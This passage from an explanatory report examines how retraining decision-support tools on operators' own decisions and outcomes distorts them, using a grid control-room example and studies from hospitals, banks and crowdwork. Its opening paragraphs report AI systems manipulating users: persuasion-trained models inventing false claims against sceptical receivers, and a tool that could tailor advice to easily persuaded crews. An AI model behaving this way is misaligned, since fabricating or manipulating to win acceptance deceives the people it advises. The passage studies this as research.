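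Both patterns are plausible in a control room that rewards a tool for accepted advice. If the tool's inputs identify who is on shift, it could learn to advise the most easily persuaded crews differently. If they don't, a few crews that like reassuring advice could make the advice more reassuring for every crew. This extrapolates from conversations with simulated users, and Zhang and colleagues say the effect is untested in real users and other domains.

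Sceptical operators are a valuable safeguard, but their scepticism could push a tool towards fabrication if the tool is rewarded only for changing their beliefs. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained with this kind of reward. Against a stubborn receiver, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for a larger one. On one test set, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Models trained against stubborn receivers also used false information more often than those trained against neutral ones.

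Evidence from real users comes from commercial services and is less dramatic. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a live trial of three versions of a chatbot, each with at least a million prompts. Users left more "Love" reactions as training gave more weight to predicted ones, but the most heavily optimised version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender that learns from its own users' reactions. In live tests, training on these reactions raised the time people spent in the app by 0.299 percent, compared with 0.269 percent for training on a separate model of their preferences. People may have stayed longer because the recommendations suited them better, or because the recommendations had changed what they wanted to watch. Time spent in the app doesn't show which of these happened, and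 a control room's acceptance rate has the same limitation.

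## When the training labels are the operators' own decisions

A tool trained on operators' decisions learns to predict what operators will do. Its loss falls as those predictions improve, whether or not the operators are making the right decisions. For example, suppose an engineering study of the line in the margin example puts the right margin at 15 percent. The tool starts at 20, and the crew leaves a margin of 4 + 0.6θ on average, as before.

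| Version | Tool's margin | Crew's average margin | Tool minus crew | Crew minus study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 16 | 4 | +1 |
| Second | 16 | 13.6 | 2.4 | −1.4 |
| Third | 13.6 | 12.16 | 1.44 | −2.84 |
| Fourth | 12.16 | 11.30 | 0.86 | −3.70 |
| Settled | 10 | 10 | 0 | −5 |

The tool drops from 16 to 13.6 between the first and second rounds of retraining, passing 15. Retraining wouldn't stop even at 15, because a crew leaves 13 when the tool is at 15. Once the tool settles at 10, its average prediction error is zero, but the line has 5 points less spare capacity than it needs. An engineer who tracked only the prediction error would have seen it improve in every round.

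Better optimisation would not help, because 10 is also the optimal margin as long as the crew's scatter stays constant. Recording more shifts would only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

The tool ends at 10 because the crew considered 10 percent enough all along. Whether the crew follows the tool to save effort or because of anchoring, its average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6θ, which equals θ only when θ is 10. The slope b affects how many rounds the tool takes to get there, but not where it ends up. Retraining therefore removes whatever the first version added to the crew's own judgment. If engineers had left the tool at 20, the crew would have stayed within a point of the right margin. But if the right margin in the study had been 10, retraining would have corrected an overcautious tool. Training on operators' decisions makes sense when the operators are closer to the right answer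 than the tool is, but engineers can't tell from the log whether they are.

Engineers could use the study's figure as the label instead. Every refit would then give 15, because that label doesn't depend on the crew, but the crew would still trim the margin to 13. To get 15 percent on the line, the tool's setting would have to be about 18.3. Engineers must decide whether the loss should measure how far the tool's setting is from the right margin, (θ − 15)², or how far the line is from it, (y − 15)². With the second loss, they would be steering the crew with a setting they know is too high, and the crew may trim it harder once it finds out. Showing the crew the study would be more honest, and might also change its view that 10 percent is enough.

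### Plotting decisions against advice

Sühr and colleagues built a general model of this problem, in which a firm trains each new system on the decisions people made with help from the previous one, because finding the right answers would cost too much. For example, a company that sells a diagnostic tool might train it on every diagnosis doctors make, right or wrong. In their model, the right answer to each case stays fixed while the labels change.

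The model can be drawn as a graph, with the quality of the advice on the horizontal axis and the average quality of the decisions people make with it on the vertical axis, both measured against the right answer. The firm can't draw this graph because it can't measure quality. Sühr and colleagues assume that each new model reproduces the latest decisions perfectly, so its advice is as good as those decisions. Where the curve meets the 45-degree line, people neither improve on the advice nor make it worse, so the next model has the same quality and the point is stable.

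Suppose first that people given advice of quality q, as a percentage of the best possible, make decisions of quality 45 + 0.5q. A tool that starts at 60 leads to decisions at 75. The next version, trained on those decisions, starts at 75 and leads to decisions at 82.5. The one after that leads to 86.25, and quality approaches 90. The curve is above the 45-degree line between 60 and 90, so people improve on every version.

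Suppose instead that people make decisions of quality 30 + 0.5q, perhaps because they often override good advice for bad reasons. A tool that starts at 80 leads to decisions at 70, and repeated retraining lowers them to 65, then 62.5, approaching 60. Here the curve is below the line, and each version learns the mistakes people added to the previous version's advice.

Sühr and colleagues proved that both kinds of path settle after a finite number of rounds. Quality never falls from one version to the next if the curve is never below the line, and never rises if the curve is never above it. Because quality has limits and the researchers ignore differences below a certain size, it must eventually stop changing. An engineer therefore can't conclude that a tool improved just because it settled.

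A curve can also cross the line several times. Consider a crew that builds on good advice but loses its bearings with bad advice:

- If q is below 60, decisions have a quality of 55 + 0.5(q − 60).
- If q is between 60 and 80, they have a quality of 70 + 1.5(q − 70).
- If q is above 80, they have a quality of 85 + 0.5(q − 80).

This curve meets the line at 50, 70 and 90. A tool that starts at 72 goes to 73, 74.5, 76.75, 80.1 and 85.1, and approaches 90. A tool that starts at 68 goes to 67, 65.5, 63.25, 59.9 and 54.9, and approaches 50. A tool stays at 70 only if it starts exactly there. The first two tools start 4 points apart and end up 40 points apart. In every round, the gap between advice and decisions is the same size on both paths, so measuring how much operators change the advice would not show which path a tool was on.

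Operators can respond differently to two equally good models, so one curve can't always describe the whole response. In the margin example, settings of 14 and 16 are equally good because each is one point from the study's figure of 15. But the crew leaves 12.4 with the first setting and 13.6 with the second, so its decisions are off by 2.6 and 1.4 points respectively. Sühr and colleagues allow for this by letting the response depend on the model itself as well as on its quality, although they draw the curve as a function of quality alone.

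They also consider models that learn imperfectly, which tilts the 45-degree line. Suppose each new version in the improving example achieves only 95 percent of the quality of the decisions it learns from. The tool's quality then settles at about 81 instead of 90, and the quality of the decisions people make with it settles at about 86. The tool's loss is larger than 5 percent because each version learns from decisions made with a previous version that already fell short.

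### What the knapsack experiment adds

The knapsack experiment described earlier measured part of such a curve. Of the 1,408 people in the United Kingdom who completed it, Sühr and colleagues excluded 119 who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button, leaving 1,289. People reached 89.4 percent of the best possible value when the advice they received reached 72 percent, and 92.6 percent when it reached 92 percent.

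People therefore improved on the worst advice by about 17.5 points and on the best by about half a point, a gain indistinguishable from zero. The measured curve stays above the 45-degree line until it reaches 92 percent, which Sühr and colleagues treat as a stable point. If a firm started with the worst model and could copy people's solutions perfectly, its second model would score 89.4 percent. A straight line between the two ends of the measured range suggests that people would reach about 92.2 percent with that model. Nearly all the improvement would come in the first two rounds because people's results depended so little on the advice.

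This is encouraging for firms that train on human decisions, since even a poor first model would lead to slightly better results than the 90.9 percent that people achieved alone. But 92 percent was also the best advice anyone in the experiment received, so nobody knows whether people would have improved on advice at 95 percent or made it worse. The result also depends on how quality is measured. People without advice found the best possible solution to about 20 percent of the problems, and the three weakest models almost never did. By this measure people improved on all six models, so the experiment found no stable point.

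Bonuses of up to 20 pence for each percentage point above 70 made no detectable difference to people without advice. Sühr and colleagues infer that bonuses would be unlikely to shift the curve, which assumes that money matters no more to people with advice than to those without it.

If each person had submitted the better of their own solution and the model's, the improvement would have been larger than from the bonuses, with a higher curve and a stable point above 92 percent. The benefit of this rule grew as the models improved, because people who departed from good advice usually ended up with a worse solution. A knapsack program can apply the rule automatically by adding up the values, but a control room would need a reference outcome for each decision.

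Retraining the models during the experiment would have required successive rounds, so Sühr and colleagues trained all six in advance on optimal solutions. They checked afterwards that models trained on participants' solutions covered a similar range of quality, but two models of equal quality can make different mistakes. A model trained on people's decisions would repeat their mistakes, which may be the ones they are least likely to notice. The task was also new to the participants, 97 percent of whom had never heard of the knapsack problem. Grid operators know their network far better, but unlike the participants, they don't see the value of each decision on screen as they make it.

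### Labels that people give after seeing a suggestion

Researchers have also run experiments with people whose job is to produce the labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers gave more than 7,000 labels in subjective tasks, some of them after seeing a language model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's.

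The researchers then evaluated the model against these labels using its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many cases of a given kind a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. For some labels, the same model scored up to 0.56 higher than it did against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. Similarly, in the margin example, a tool that holds a margin of 20 is 10 points from the margin the crew would choose alone, but only 4 points from the margin the crew leaves after seeing the tool's.

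An earlier study, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), gave some annotators personal models that were retrained on the labels they chose while seeing suggestions. After 40 labels, each personal model disagreed with a fixed version on at least ten cases. The researchers had worried that updated suggestions would make annotators less critical, but the results were mixed. One annotator accepted fewer suggestions overall as the model adapted. The annotator who accepted the most in the second round had a model that stayed closer to the fixed one. With so few annotators, these patterns could easily be individual quirks.

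If engineers recorded operators' decisions before showing them the tool's proposal, the labels would be free of the tool's influence but would still contain the operators' own errors. In the margin example, the crew would enter 10, and a tool trained on those entries would reach 10 in a single round instead of approaching it over several.

### Hospital models that change the outcomes they learn from

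The closest evidence from professionals comes from hospitals. The labels there are usually outcomes, such as whether a patient died, rather than clinicians' decisions. But those decisions affect the outcomes, so a retrained model still learns partly from how clinicians responded to its predecessor.

A correct prediction can lead operators to prevent the outcome it predicted, which makes the resulting training label misleading. In the earlier alarm example, the crew acted on a correct warning, the log recorded a safe load, and the next version, retrained on that log, gave no warning.

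Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed this problem for medical risk scores in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. A new score that replaces one already prompting treatment is miscalibrated, because its training data reflect the treatment that the old score prompted. They also showed that repeated updates can make a score perform worse in practice even as the methods for fitting it improve. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) gives the example of EuroSCORE2, a heart-risk score. If researchers refitted it directly to current patients, it would estimate their risk after a doctor had seen the existing score and possibly acted on it, but a doctor deciding whether to act needs to know the risk without that action.

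Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, estimated the size of the effect by simulation, using records of about 130,000 patients in intensive care. For the retraining test, they:

1. divided the records into ten periods of equal length;
2. trained a model to predict deaths from the data for one period;
3. applied it to the next period and changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if staff had acted on the warning in time;
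4. retrained the model with those changes in place, and repeated the process.

The effective intervention rate is the proportion of correct warnings that prevented a death. The lowest nonzero rate in the simulations was 5 percent. At that rate, with the alarm threshold set to catch 90 percent of deaths, one round of retraining reduced the model's specificity (the share of survivors for whom it correctly raises no alarm) from 0.44 to 0.27. The share of survivors with false alarms therefore rose from 56 to 73 percent. Most of the loss came in the first one or two rounds, and performance was relatively stable afterward.

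Prevented deaths may not explain all of this loss. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1 percent of the patients whom the model had correctly predicted would survive, to represent neglect by staff who relied on the prediction. Far more patients survive than die, so relabeling a small percentage of survivors can add many wrong labels. The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports that the model lost between 9 and 39 percent of its specificity after one retraining, and that no method of updating worked in every case.

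One model can also spoil the labels used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated using a kidney-injury model to prevent some injuries and the resulting deaths, and then trained a separate model to predict deaths. If the kidney model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data became survivals, and the second model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. A control room with separate tools for congestion and voltage could have the same problem, even if engineers never retrained either tool on its own results.

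The best estimate for a system in use comes from CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration in patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. According to *From compute to care*, it runs every hour and pages doctors and the nurse in charge when a patient is at high risk. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025), Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34, and their agreement was associated with what they did next.

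Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining. They judged that CHARTwatch most closely matched a setting in which an alert had a 10 percent chance of saving the patient. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random one who doesn't. For CHARTwatch, each round of retraining changed the AUC by less than 2 percent, but the changes added up over time.

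This effect is much smaller than the one Vaid and colleagues found in their simulation, where a 5 percent intervention rate cut the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 in one round. The two groups studied different patients and outcomes, and the simulated neglect may account for some of the difference. The CHARTwatch results also come from a conference poster that gives few details. Retraining on treated patients probably does some damage, but the two studies don't establish how much. Colacci and colleagues' evidence on how often clinicians act deserves more weight, because they observed it, whereas Vaid and colleagues had to assume it.

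A wrong prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care is dying. If the staff switch to palliative care, the patient may die, and the record then supports the prediction. The next model learns from that record and makes the same mistake with more confidence.

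Adam and colleagues simulated this with hospital records, training a model on the earliest patients and updating it every year up to 2019. In the worst case, every false alarm was recorded as a positive case. Models deteriorated against the true outcomes, while the recorded outcomes could make them appear stable or even improving. Large neural networks that wrongly flagged 20 percent of negative cases deteriorated much faster than simple models, because they were better at learning the false labels. Statistical methods for finding mislabelled cases helped little, and on credit data they did no better than chance at finding labels that the model itself had corrupted. The worst case represented full automation, so a crew that rejected some of the bad advice should slow the deterioration.

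Measured accuracy can therefore mislead reviewers in both directions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) sets out the exact conditions under which a deployed model can harm patients and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. It adds that a decline in this ability may be a sign that the model is helping. Similarly, a tool on a grid might forecast that a transformer will fail on a busy evening. If the crew takes the transformer out of service early, the log lists it as unavailable and the forecast looks right. The forecast looks wrong if the crew reduces the load and the transformer survives, although it may have been useful. Even a model still in development can have this problem. *The early warning paradox* (Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) used records from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluations can give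 paradoxical results if they overlook the effect of a warning system already in use.

None of these studies took place in a control room, and none followed professionals through several rounds of real retraining. The mechanism should carry over, since operators act on warnings to prevent overloads just as doctors act on them to prevent deaths, but the size of the effect will probably differ. Grid operators may act on a much larger share of warnings than the 5 or 10 percent in these simulations, which would corrupt more labels. But engineers can often calculate what the power flows would have been if nobody had acted, whereas doctors can't observe how the same patient would have fared without treatment.

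### Outcomes that appear only for some decisions

Some outcomes are missing from the log because of what the operators decided, a problem researchers call selective labels. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a control room finds out whether a switching plan works only if someone carries it out. For alarms the pattern is reversed. When the crew acts, the log doesn't show whether an overload would have happened otherwise, so the missing outcomes are mostly from the cases that looked most dangerous.

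Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that missing outcomes can mislead retraining even if nobody reacts to the model. Their example translates easily to switching plans. Suppose 10 percent of the plans are familiar (x = 1), 90 percent are unfamiliar (x = −1), and all of them would work. A tool estimates the probability that a plan will work as

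1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θx)).

Its parameter θ ranges from 0 to 3. At 0, the tool gives every plan a 50 percent chance. Higher values raise that chance for familiar plans and lower it for unfamiliar ones. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the tool gave to what happened.

If the log included outcomes for all the plans, the best setting would be θ = 0, because any preference for familiar plans makes the estimates worse for the other 90 percent. But suppose operators carry out only the plans that the tool gives at least a 50 percent chance of working. If θ starts anywhere above 0, they carry out only familiar plans. These all work, so refitting on the log moves θ to its upper limit of 3. At that setting, the tool gives unfamiliar plans less than a 5 percent chance of working. Its loss is 0.05 on the plans in the log but 2.75 on all the plans, compared with 0.69 on all the plans at θ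 = 0.

The distance between the two results can be as large as the whole permitted range. The example is deliberately extreme, since the range excludes the negative values of θ that would favour unfamiliar plans, but it still rules out any general guarantee for retraining on accepted cases alone. The convergence theorem described earlier assumes that engineers see the outcomes of all cases, and a small ε doesn't make up for missing outcomes.

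Valdrighi and colleagues propose to include the rejected cases and assume the worst about them, within limits. For each rejected case, engineers specify a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the probability of a positive outcome (y = 1). Let Δ be the loss if the outcome is positive minus the loss if it is negative. The retraining procedure then uses

ℓ(x, 0; θ) + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

in place of the unknown loss. This expression is never lower than the expected loss for any probability between l and u. For accepted cases, the procedure uses the ordinary loss.

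The method stays close to the stable model that full information would give, although it may not converge. Let κ be the largest distance between the model it produces in one round and the model that full information would have produced in that round. In the long run, its distance from the stable model is at most

κ ÷ (1 − εβ/γ).

If εβ/γ is 0.6, the limit is 2.5κ. κ is small if operators reject few plans or if engineers can set l and u close together.

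Past decisions can narrow the limits if similar cases have similar outcomes. Suppose plans that load a line to 80 percent work 95 percent of the time, and the chance of success changes by at most 2 percentage points for each point of loading. Then a rejected plan that would have loaded the line to 90 percent had a 75 to 100 percent chance of success. As operators accept a wider variety of plans, more of the rejected plans will closely match an accepted one.

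Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated bank with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The method came closer to the full-information stable model than any of the alternatives they tried, including training only on accepted applicants. They assumed the bank knew how quickly repayment rates change between similar applicants. A bank with a fixed cut-off can't learn this from the applicants it accepts, so in a further test they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

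A control room could hardly carry out rejected plans at random. Operators may also reject a plan for reasons that are not logged, such as a phone call about a faulty switch. Two plans that look alike in the data can then have very different chances of success, and the method's limits would be wrong in the cases where the operator had information missing from the log.

Operators' judgment could help fill in missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' decisions as labels when the outcome is missing and the experts consistently agree. These extra labels barely affected the model's performance on cases with known outcomes, but could greatly change its predictions for the others. In a control room, this would mean treating a plan as unsafe if every crew rejects it, which seems sensible when the crews have good reasons.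 But experts may also agree because they share a misconception, a possibility the researchers left for future work.

Agreement among experts is even weaker evidence when they all use the same tool. Suppose one crew considers 8 percent enough on a line and another prefers 12 percent. If both follow a tool that holds 10 percent, with b = 0.6, they leave 9.2 and 10.8 percent. The tool has reduced the difference from 4 points to 1.6, although neither crew has learned anything new about the line.

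## Choosing when to retrain and on which data

Whatever labels they use, engineers must also decide how much each update changes the tool, how often to update it, and how much of the old log to keep. These decisions can determine whether retraining settles and, if operators' habits change slowly, can also affect where it settles.

### How far to move at each update

Engineers don't have to replace the tool's setting with the refitted one. They can move it only a fraction η (eta) of the way. For the margin tool, the update is then

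θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(a + bθₜ − θₜ).

At the stable margin a + bθₛ = θₛ, so subtracting θₛ from both sides gives

θₜ₊₁ − θₛ = (1 − η(1 − b))(θₜ − θₛ).

With η = 1 the factor is b, as in ordinary retraining. With η = ½ it is (1 + b)/2. For the crew with b = −1.2, whose full refits swung ever more widely around 10 percent, the factor is now −0.1, so a tool that starts at 12 percent goes to 9.8 and then 10.02. For the runaway crew with b = 1.2, the factor is 1.1, so a tool that starts at 8 percent goes to 7.8 and then 7.58.

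When b is −1.2, a full refit moves the tool from 12 to 7.6, past the stable margin of 10, so stopping halfway brings it closer to 10. When b is 1.2, a refit moves the tool from 8 to 7.6, away from 10, and a smaller step only makes it leave more slowly. Some positive step works for every slope below 1, because the factor stays between −1 and 1 as long as η is less than 2/(1 − b). Above 1, only a negative η would work, which means moving the tool away from the crew's average. If the true slope were 0.6, that would drive the tool away from 10, so engineers would have to be very sure of their slope estimate.

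If their scatter stays the same, both crews have a sensitivity, ε, of 1.2, so engineers who know only ε can't tell whether smaller steps will help. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) studied gradient descent, which moves the model a short way down the slope of its loss on current data. They proved that once ε reaches γ/β, there are cases in which gradient descent fails for every sequence of positive step sizes. For ε below that threshold, they gave a step size that always works when the stable model isn't at a limit. This step size can be very small. For the crew with b = 0.6, it moves the tool about 15 percent of the way to the refit each round, so the tool needs 50 rounds to cover the distance full refits cover in six.

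Even half steps slow this crew's tool from six rounds to 14, but they also reduce its random variation around the stable margin. With 240 shifts between retrainings, that variation falls from 0.24 points to 0.16.

Small steps can also make a forecast settle at a value that isn't much use. In the alarm example with crews that act at different forecasts, full refits ended up alternating between 100 and 80 percent. Half steps from 92 move the forecast to 94, 93 and 93.5, and it settles at about 93.3. At that forecast a third of the crews act. The line peaks at 80 percent of its rating with those crews and at 100 percent with the others, so the forecast is right on average but misses by at least 6.7 points every time.

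### Leaders and followers

How often engineers update the tool can change how people behave towards it. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first, anticipating the follower's reaction, and the follower then chooses the best response to that move. Researchers had usually treated a model's developer as the leader and assumed that people respond at once. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) showed in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order depends on who adapts faster.

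They give the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. The developer can then choose a filter based on the emails each one eventually attracts, which makes the developer the leader. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the current filter hardly matters to them. The spammers then lead, because they do best by writing emails that will get through once the filter has retrained on those emails.

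Updating slowly allows a developer to lead but does not ensure it. In the theorem, the slow developer searches for the performatively optimal model using a form of the slope estimation described earlier. A developer who only refits at long intervals still ends up at a stable model, if retraining settles.

Ride-hailing drivers have taken advantage of how quickly a pricing algorithm reacts. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on drivers who sometimes logged off together. The algorithm detected a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers logged back on to earn the higher fares.

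A crew could do something similar if its controller refits after every shift. With the costs assumed earlier, a crew that considers only the current shift leaves a 16 percent margin when the tool holds 20 percent. A crew that knows the tool will copy its margin has a reason to trim further, because it will then have less to trim on the next shift. Minimising the same costs over all future shifts gives a margin of 14.5 percent. The crew spends 65 minutes on the first shift instead of 60, but its total over all shifts falls from 94 minutes to 82. Its slope is about 0.45 instead of 0.6, so a slope that engineers measured under quarterly updates might not hold under nightly ones.

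If trimming is easy on quiet nights, the crew could also choose to trim heavily then, and the tool would start the busy morning with a smaller margin. Nobody has reported this in a control room, and a crew that did it might sincerely believe the tool was too cautious.

Letting people lead isn't always bad for the developer. Zrnic and colleagues analysed a linear regression in which people can raise their features to get a higher prediction. In the simplest version, the true outcome rises by 1 for each unit of a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. Everyone can add up to B units to the feature without changing the outcome, and the developer predicts θ times the altered feature.

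If people lead and add m units, the best refit is θ = 1/(1 + m²), so they raise their prediction by m/(1 + m²). This is largest at m = 1, because beyond that point the model discounts the feature faster than people can inflate it. If the developer leads, people add all they can. With B = 2, the results are:

| | Developer leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| Units that people add | 2 | 1 |
| Fitted θ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
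| Rise in people's predictions | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Developer's extra loss (half the squared error) | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Both sides prefer the people to lead, and the people manipulate less when they do. When B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference. Zrnic and colleagues proved the same pattern for any number of features. For logistic regression, they proved that neither side does worse when people lead, and in some simulations both did strictly better.

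The linear result depends on the regression having no constant term. With a constant, the developer could subtract an increase that everyone makes, and neither order would reduce accuracy. Zrnic and colleagues also point out that people may be able to choose their own pace. If both sides want to lead, each may wait for the other to move. In a control room, the crew and the developer could also both prefer an arrangement that leaves too little margin on the line.

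In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested how the speed at which a machine adapts affects the people using it. Twenty participants used a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the participant's action and on the machine's, which the participant couldn't see. The machine's loss was lowest when it copied the participant, much as the margin tool copies its crew. The machine's action moved towards the participant's at one of seven speeds.

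At the slowest speed, participants' actions matched the game's Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, they matched the actions a leader would choose, and participants' costs were lower. In another experiment, with different participants, the machine repeatedly tested two slightly different rules for reacting to people and adjusted towards the one that gave it the lower cost. It ended close to its own best possible result, which left participants worse off even though they responded optimally to each rule. These results fit the theory well, but they come from a simple game with immediate feedback. Operators see the effects of retraining much later and have other reasons for what they do.

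### Deploying after every step or after many

Engineers can also update a model many times before releasing a new version to the crew. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared greedy deployment, which releases the model after every gradient step, with lazy deployment, which takes many steps on data collected while the same model is deployed before releasing the result. In their analysis, each step uses one new case.

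Greedy and lazy deployment both converge to the stable model when ε is below γ/β. Greedy deployment behaves like ordinary gradient descent on a loss with curvature γ − εβ instead of γ, so it converges quickly when people barely react and slowly when ε is near γ/β. Lazy deployment comes closer to a full refit each time, so it resembles repeated retraining.

Lazy deployment can require far fewer releases than greedy deployment, but it needs more data. Suppose the aim is an average squared distance of 0.0001 from the stable model. Ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs about 10,000 cases and 10,000 releases. If the number of cases between releases grows with the square of the round number, lazy deployment needs about 100 releases and several hundred thousand cases.

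In simulations, greedy deployment did better when people reacted weakly and lazy deployment did better when they reacted strongly. In the credit-scoring simulation, for example, greedy deployment was ahead at ε = 0.001 and lazy deployment was far ahead at ε = 100, which is well outside the range the proofs cover. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also mention the burden on users of adapting to each new model. This burden is probably heavy for operators, who may need training and a revised procedure before a release. Most control rooms would therefore have to use lazy deployment, but with a dozen crews they may wait years for the data it needs.

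### When operators remember earlier versions

The basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the model in use. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, removed this assumption. In their stateful version, the new data dₜ depend on the previous data and the current model:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

The transition map, Tr, is the rule for how people's behaviour changes from one round to the next. A stable pair is a model and a data distribution where the distribution no longer changes while the model stays in use, and the model is the best fit to that distribution.

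In one of their examples, some groups respond to the current model while others still respond to older ones. Suppose half the crews have trained on the current version of the margin tool and half are one version behind. With b = 0.6 and a starting value of 20 percent, engineers who retrain every quarter bring the tool within half a point of 10 after nine quarters and nine retrainings. If they wait two quarters each time so that every crew can catch up, they need twelve quarters but only six retrainings. Brown and colleagues found the same trade-off in general for groups that respond slowly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis of immediate and delayed retraining to systems that learn a policy.

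In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, a fraction δ of the data reflects the response to the current model and the rest carries over from the previous round. With squared loss, refitting on this mix every round moves the model a fraction δ of the way to where a refit on the current response alone would put it. This is why slow adjustment by the crew let retraining settle when b was −1.2 but not when it was 1.2.

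Memory can also prevent retraining from settling. Suppose a crew's new margin is 1 + 0.6 times its previous margin + 0.6 times the tool's setting. A short trial that changed only the setting would show a slope of 0.6, which looks safe. But after retraining, the setting equals the crew's previous margin, so the combined slope is 1.2. The setting rises from 10 percent to 13, 16.6 and 20.9 percent over three rounds. Brown and colleagues used such a response to show that the limit on ε can be stricter when people have memory. With squared loss, ε has to be below ½ instead of 1 in this example. Waiting for the crew to adjust before retraining would not help, because its margin would eventually change by 1.5 points for each point the setting changes.

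Slow changes in operators' judgment create a different problem. Suppose the crew considers 10 percent enough when it first gets the tool, but each quarter its idea of enough moves a tenth of the way towards the margin it actually leaves. In any one quarter, it still leaves 0.4 times its own figure plus 0.6 times the tool's. The schedule then determines where the tool settles:

| Retraining, using the latest quarter's log | First version holds 20 | First version holds 5 |
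|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| Every year | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| Never | Crew's margin approaches 20 | Crew's margin approaches 5 |

Quarterly retraining happens before the crew has changed much, so it largely preserves the crew's original judgment. Yearly retraining gives the crew more time to get used to the first version. In the long run this crew accepts whatever margin the tool holds, so every margin is stable and the stability condition can't be used to choose among them. If an engineering study finds that the right margin is 15 percent, slower retraining is better when the first version holds 20 percent and worse when it holds 5 percent.

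This crew is invented, and nobody seems to have measured how fast operators' standards drift. But a trial of a few weeks would miss such a change. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a long-term version of performative risk, which is the loss a model would have if it stayed in use indefinitely. Engineers would have to leave one version of the model in place much longer than usual to estimate this risk for a control room.

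### How much past data to keep

The retraining described so far uses only data from the latest version of the model. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied retraining that also uses data from earlier versions. Adding the earlier data does not change which models are stable, because once the model stops changing, all the data come from the operators' response to that same model.

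Averaging the last two data sets can make retraining converge in cases where the latest data alone would not guarantee it. When changes in the data are measured with the χ² divergence, averaging raises the threshold for convergence from 1 to about 1.155. The paper that proves this result calls the improvement modest, and also proves limits on what any combination of past data can achieve.

Engineers could go further and fit each version to the whole log. For the margin tool, if every version has the same number of shifts, the new setting is the average of all the crew's past averages. After t rounds, this is the same as moving 1/t of the way to the latest refit. Keeping old data therefore works like a step that shrinks over time. This table gives the number of retrainings that each method needs to bring the tool within half a point of 10 percent and keep it there, from the same starting margins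 as before:

| Method | b = 0.6, start at 20 | b = −1.2, start at 12 | b = 1.2, start at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest log | 6 | Never | Never |
| Halfway to the latest refit | 14 | 1 | Never |
| Last two logs | 9 | 7 | Never |
| Whole log | About 660 | 2 | Never |

At one retraining per quarter, 660 retrainings would take 165 years. Fitting the whole log works very well for a crew that overreacts in the opposite direction, but very poorly for an ordinary crew that follows the tool fairly closely. It also keeps data from before changes to the network or the roster.

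### A guarantee for any response

Fitting all the data helps when no single model is stable. Farina and Perdomo (2026) return to the threshold example in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. In this example, people produce 1 if the model predicts less than ½ and 0 otherwise. Fitting only the latest batch makes the model alternate between 0 and 1, with a squared loss of 1 each time.

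An engineer who starts at 0 and retrains on all past data deploys the models 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on. The later models are all ½ or slightly below, and their loss approaches ¼. About half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so the best fixed prediction in hindsight is ½, which also has a loss of ¼.

Fitting each new model to all past data is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex and its gradients are bounded. Regret is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the single model that best fits all the resulting data. An algorithm has no regret if its regret, divided by the number of rounds T, is guaranteed to shrink towards zero whatever data arrive. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps also has no regret, even if the loss is only convex.

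Farina and Perdomo proved that the models from any such algorithm form a performatively stable mixture. In a mixture, the developer draws one of the models at random each time, and people respond to the one drawn. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. Their proof splits the mixture's possible disadvantage into two parts:

1. The cases in the log may differ by chance from what each model produces on average. Because each case comes from the model in use at the time, these differences average out to zero.
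2. On the cases that did occur, the disadvantage compared with any single model is at most the regret divided by T.

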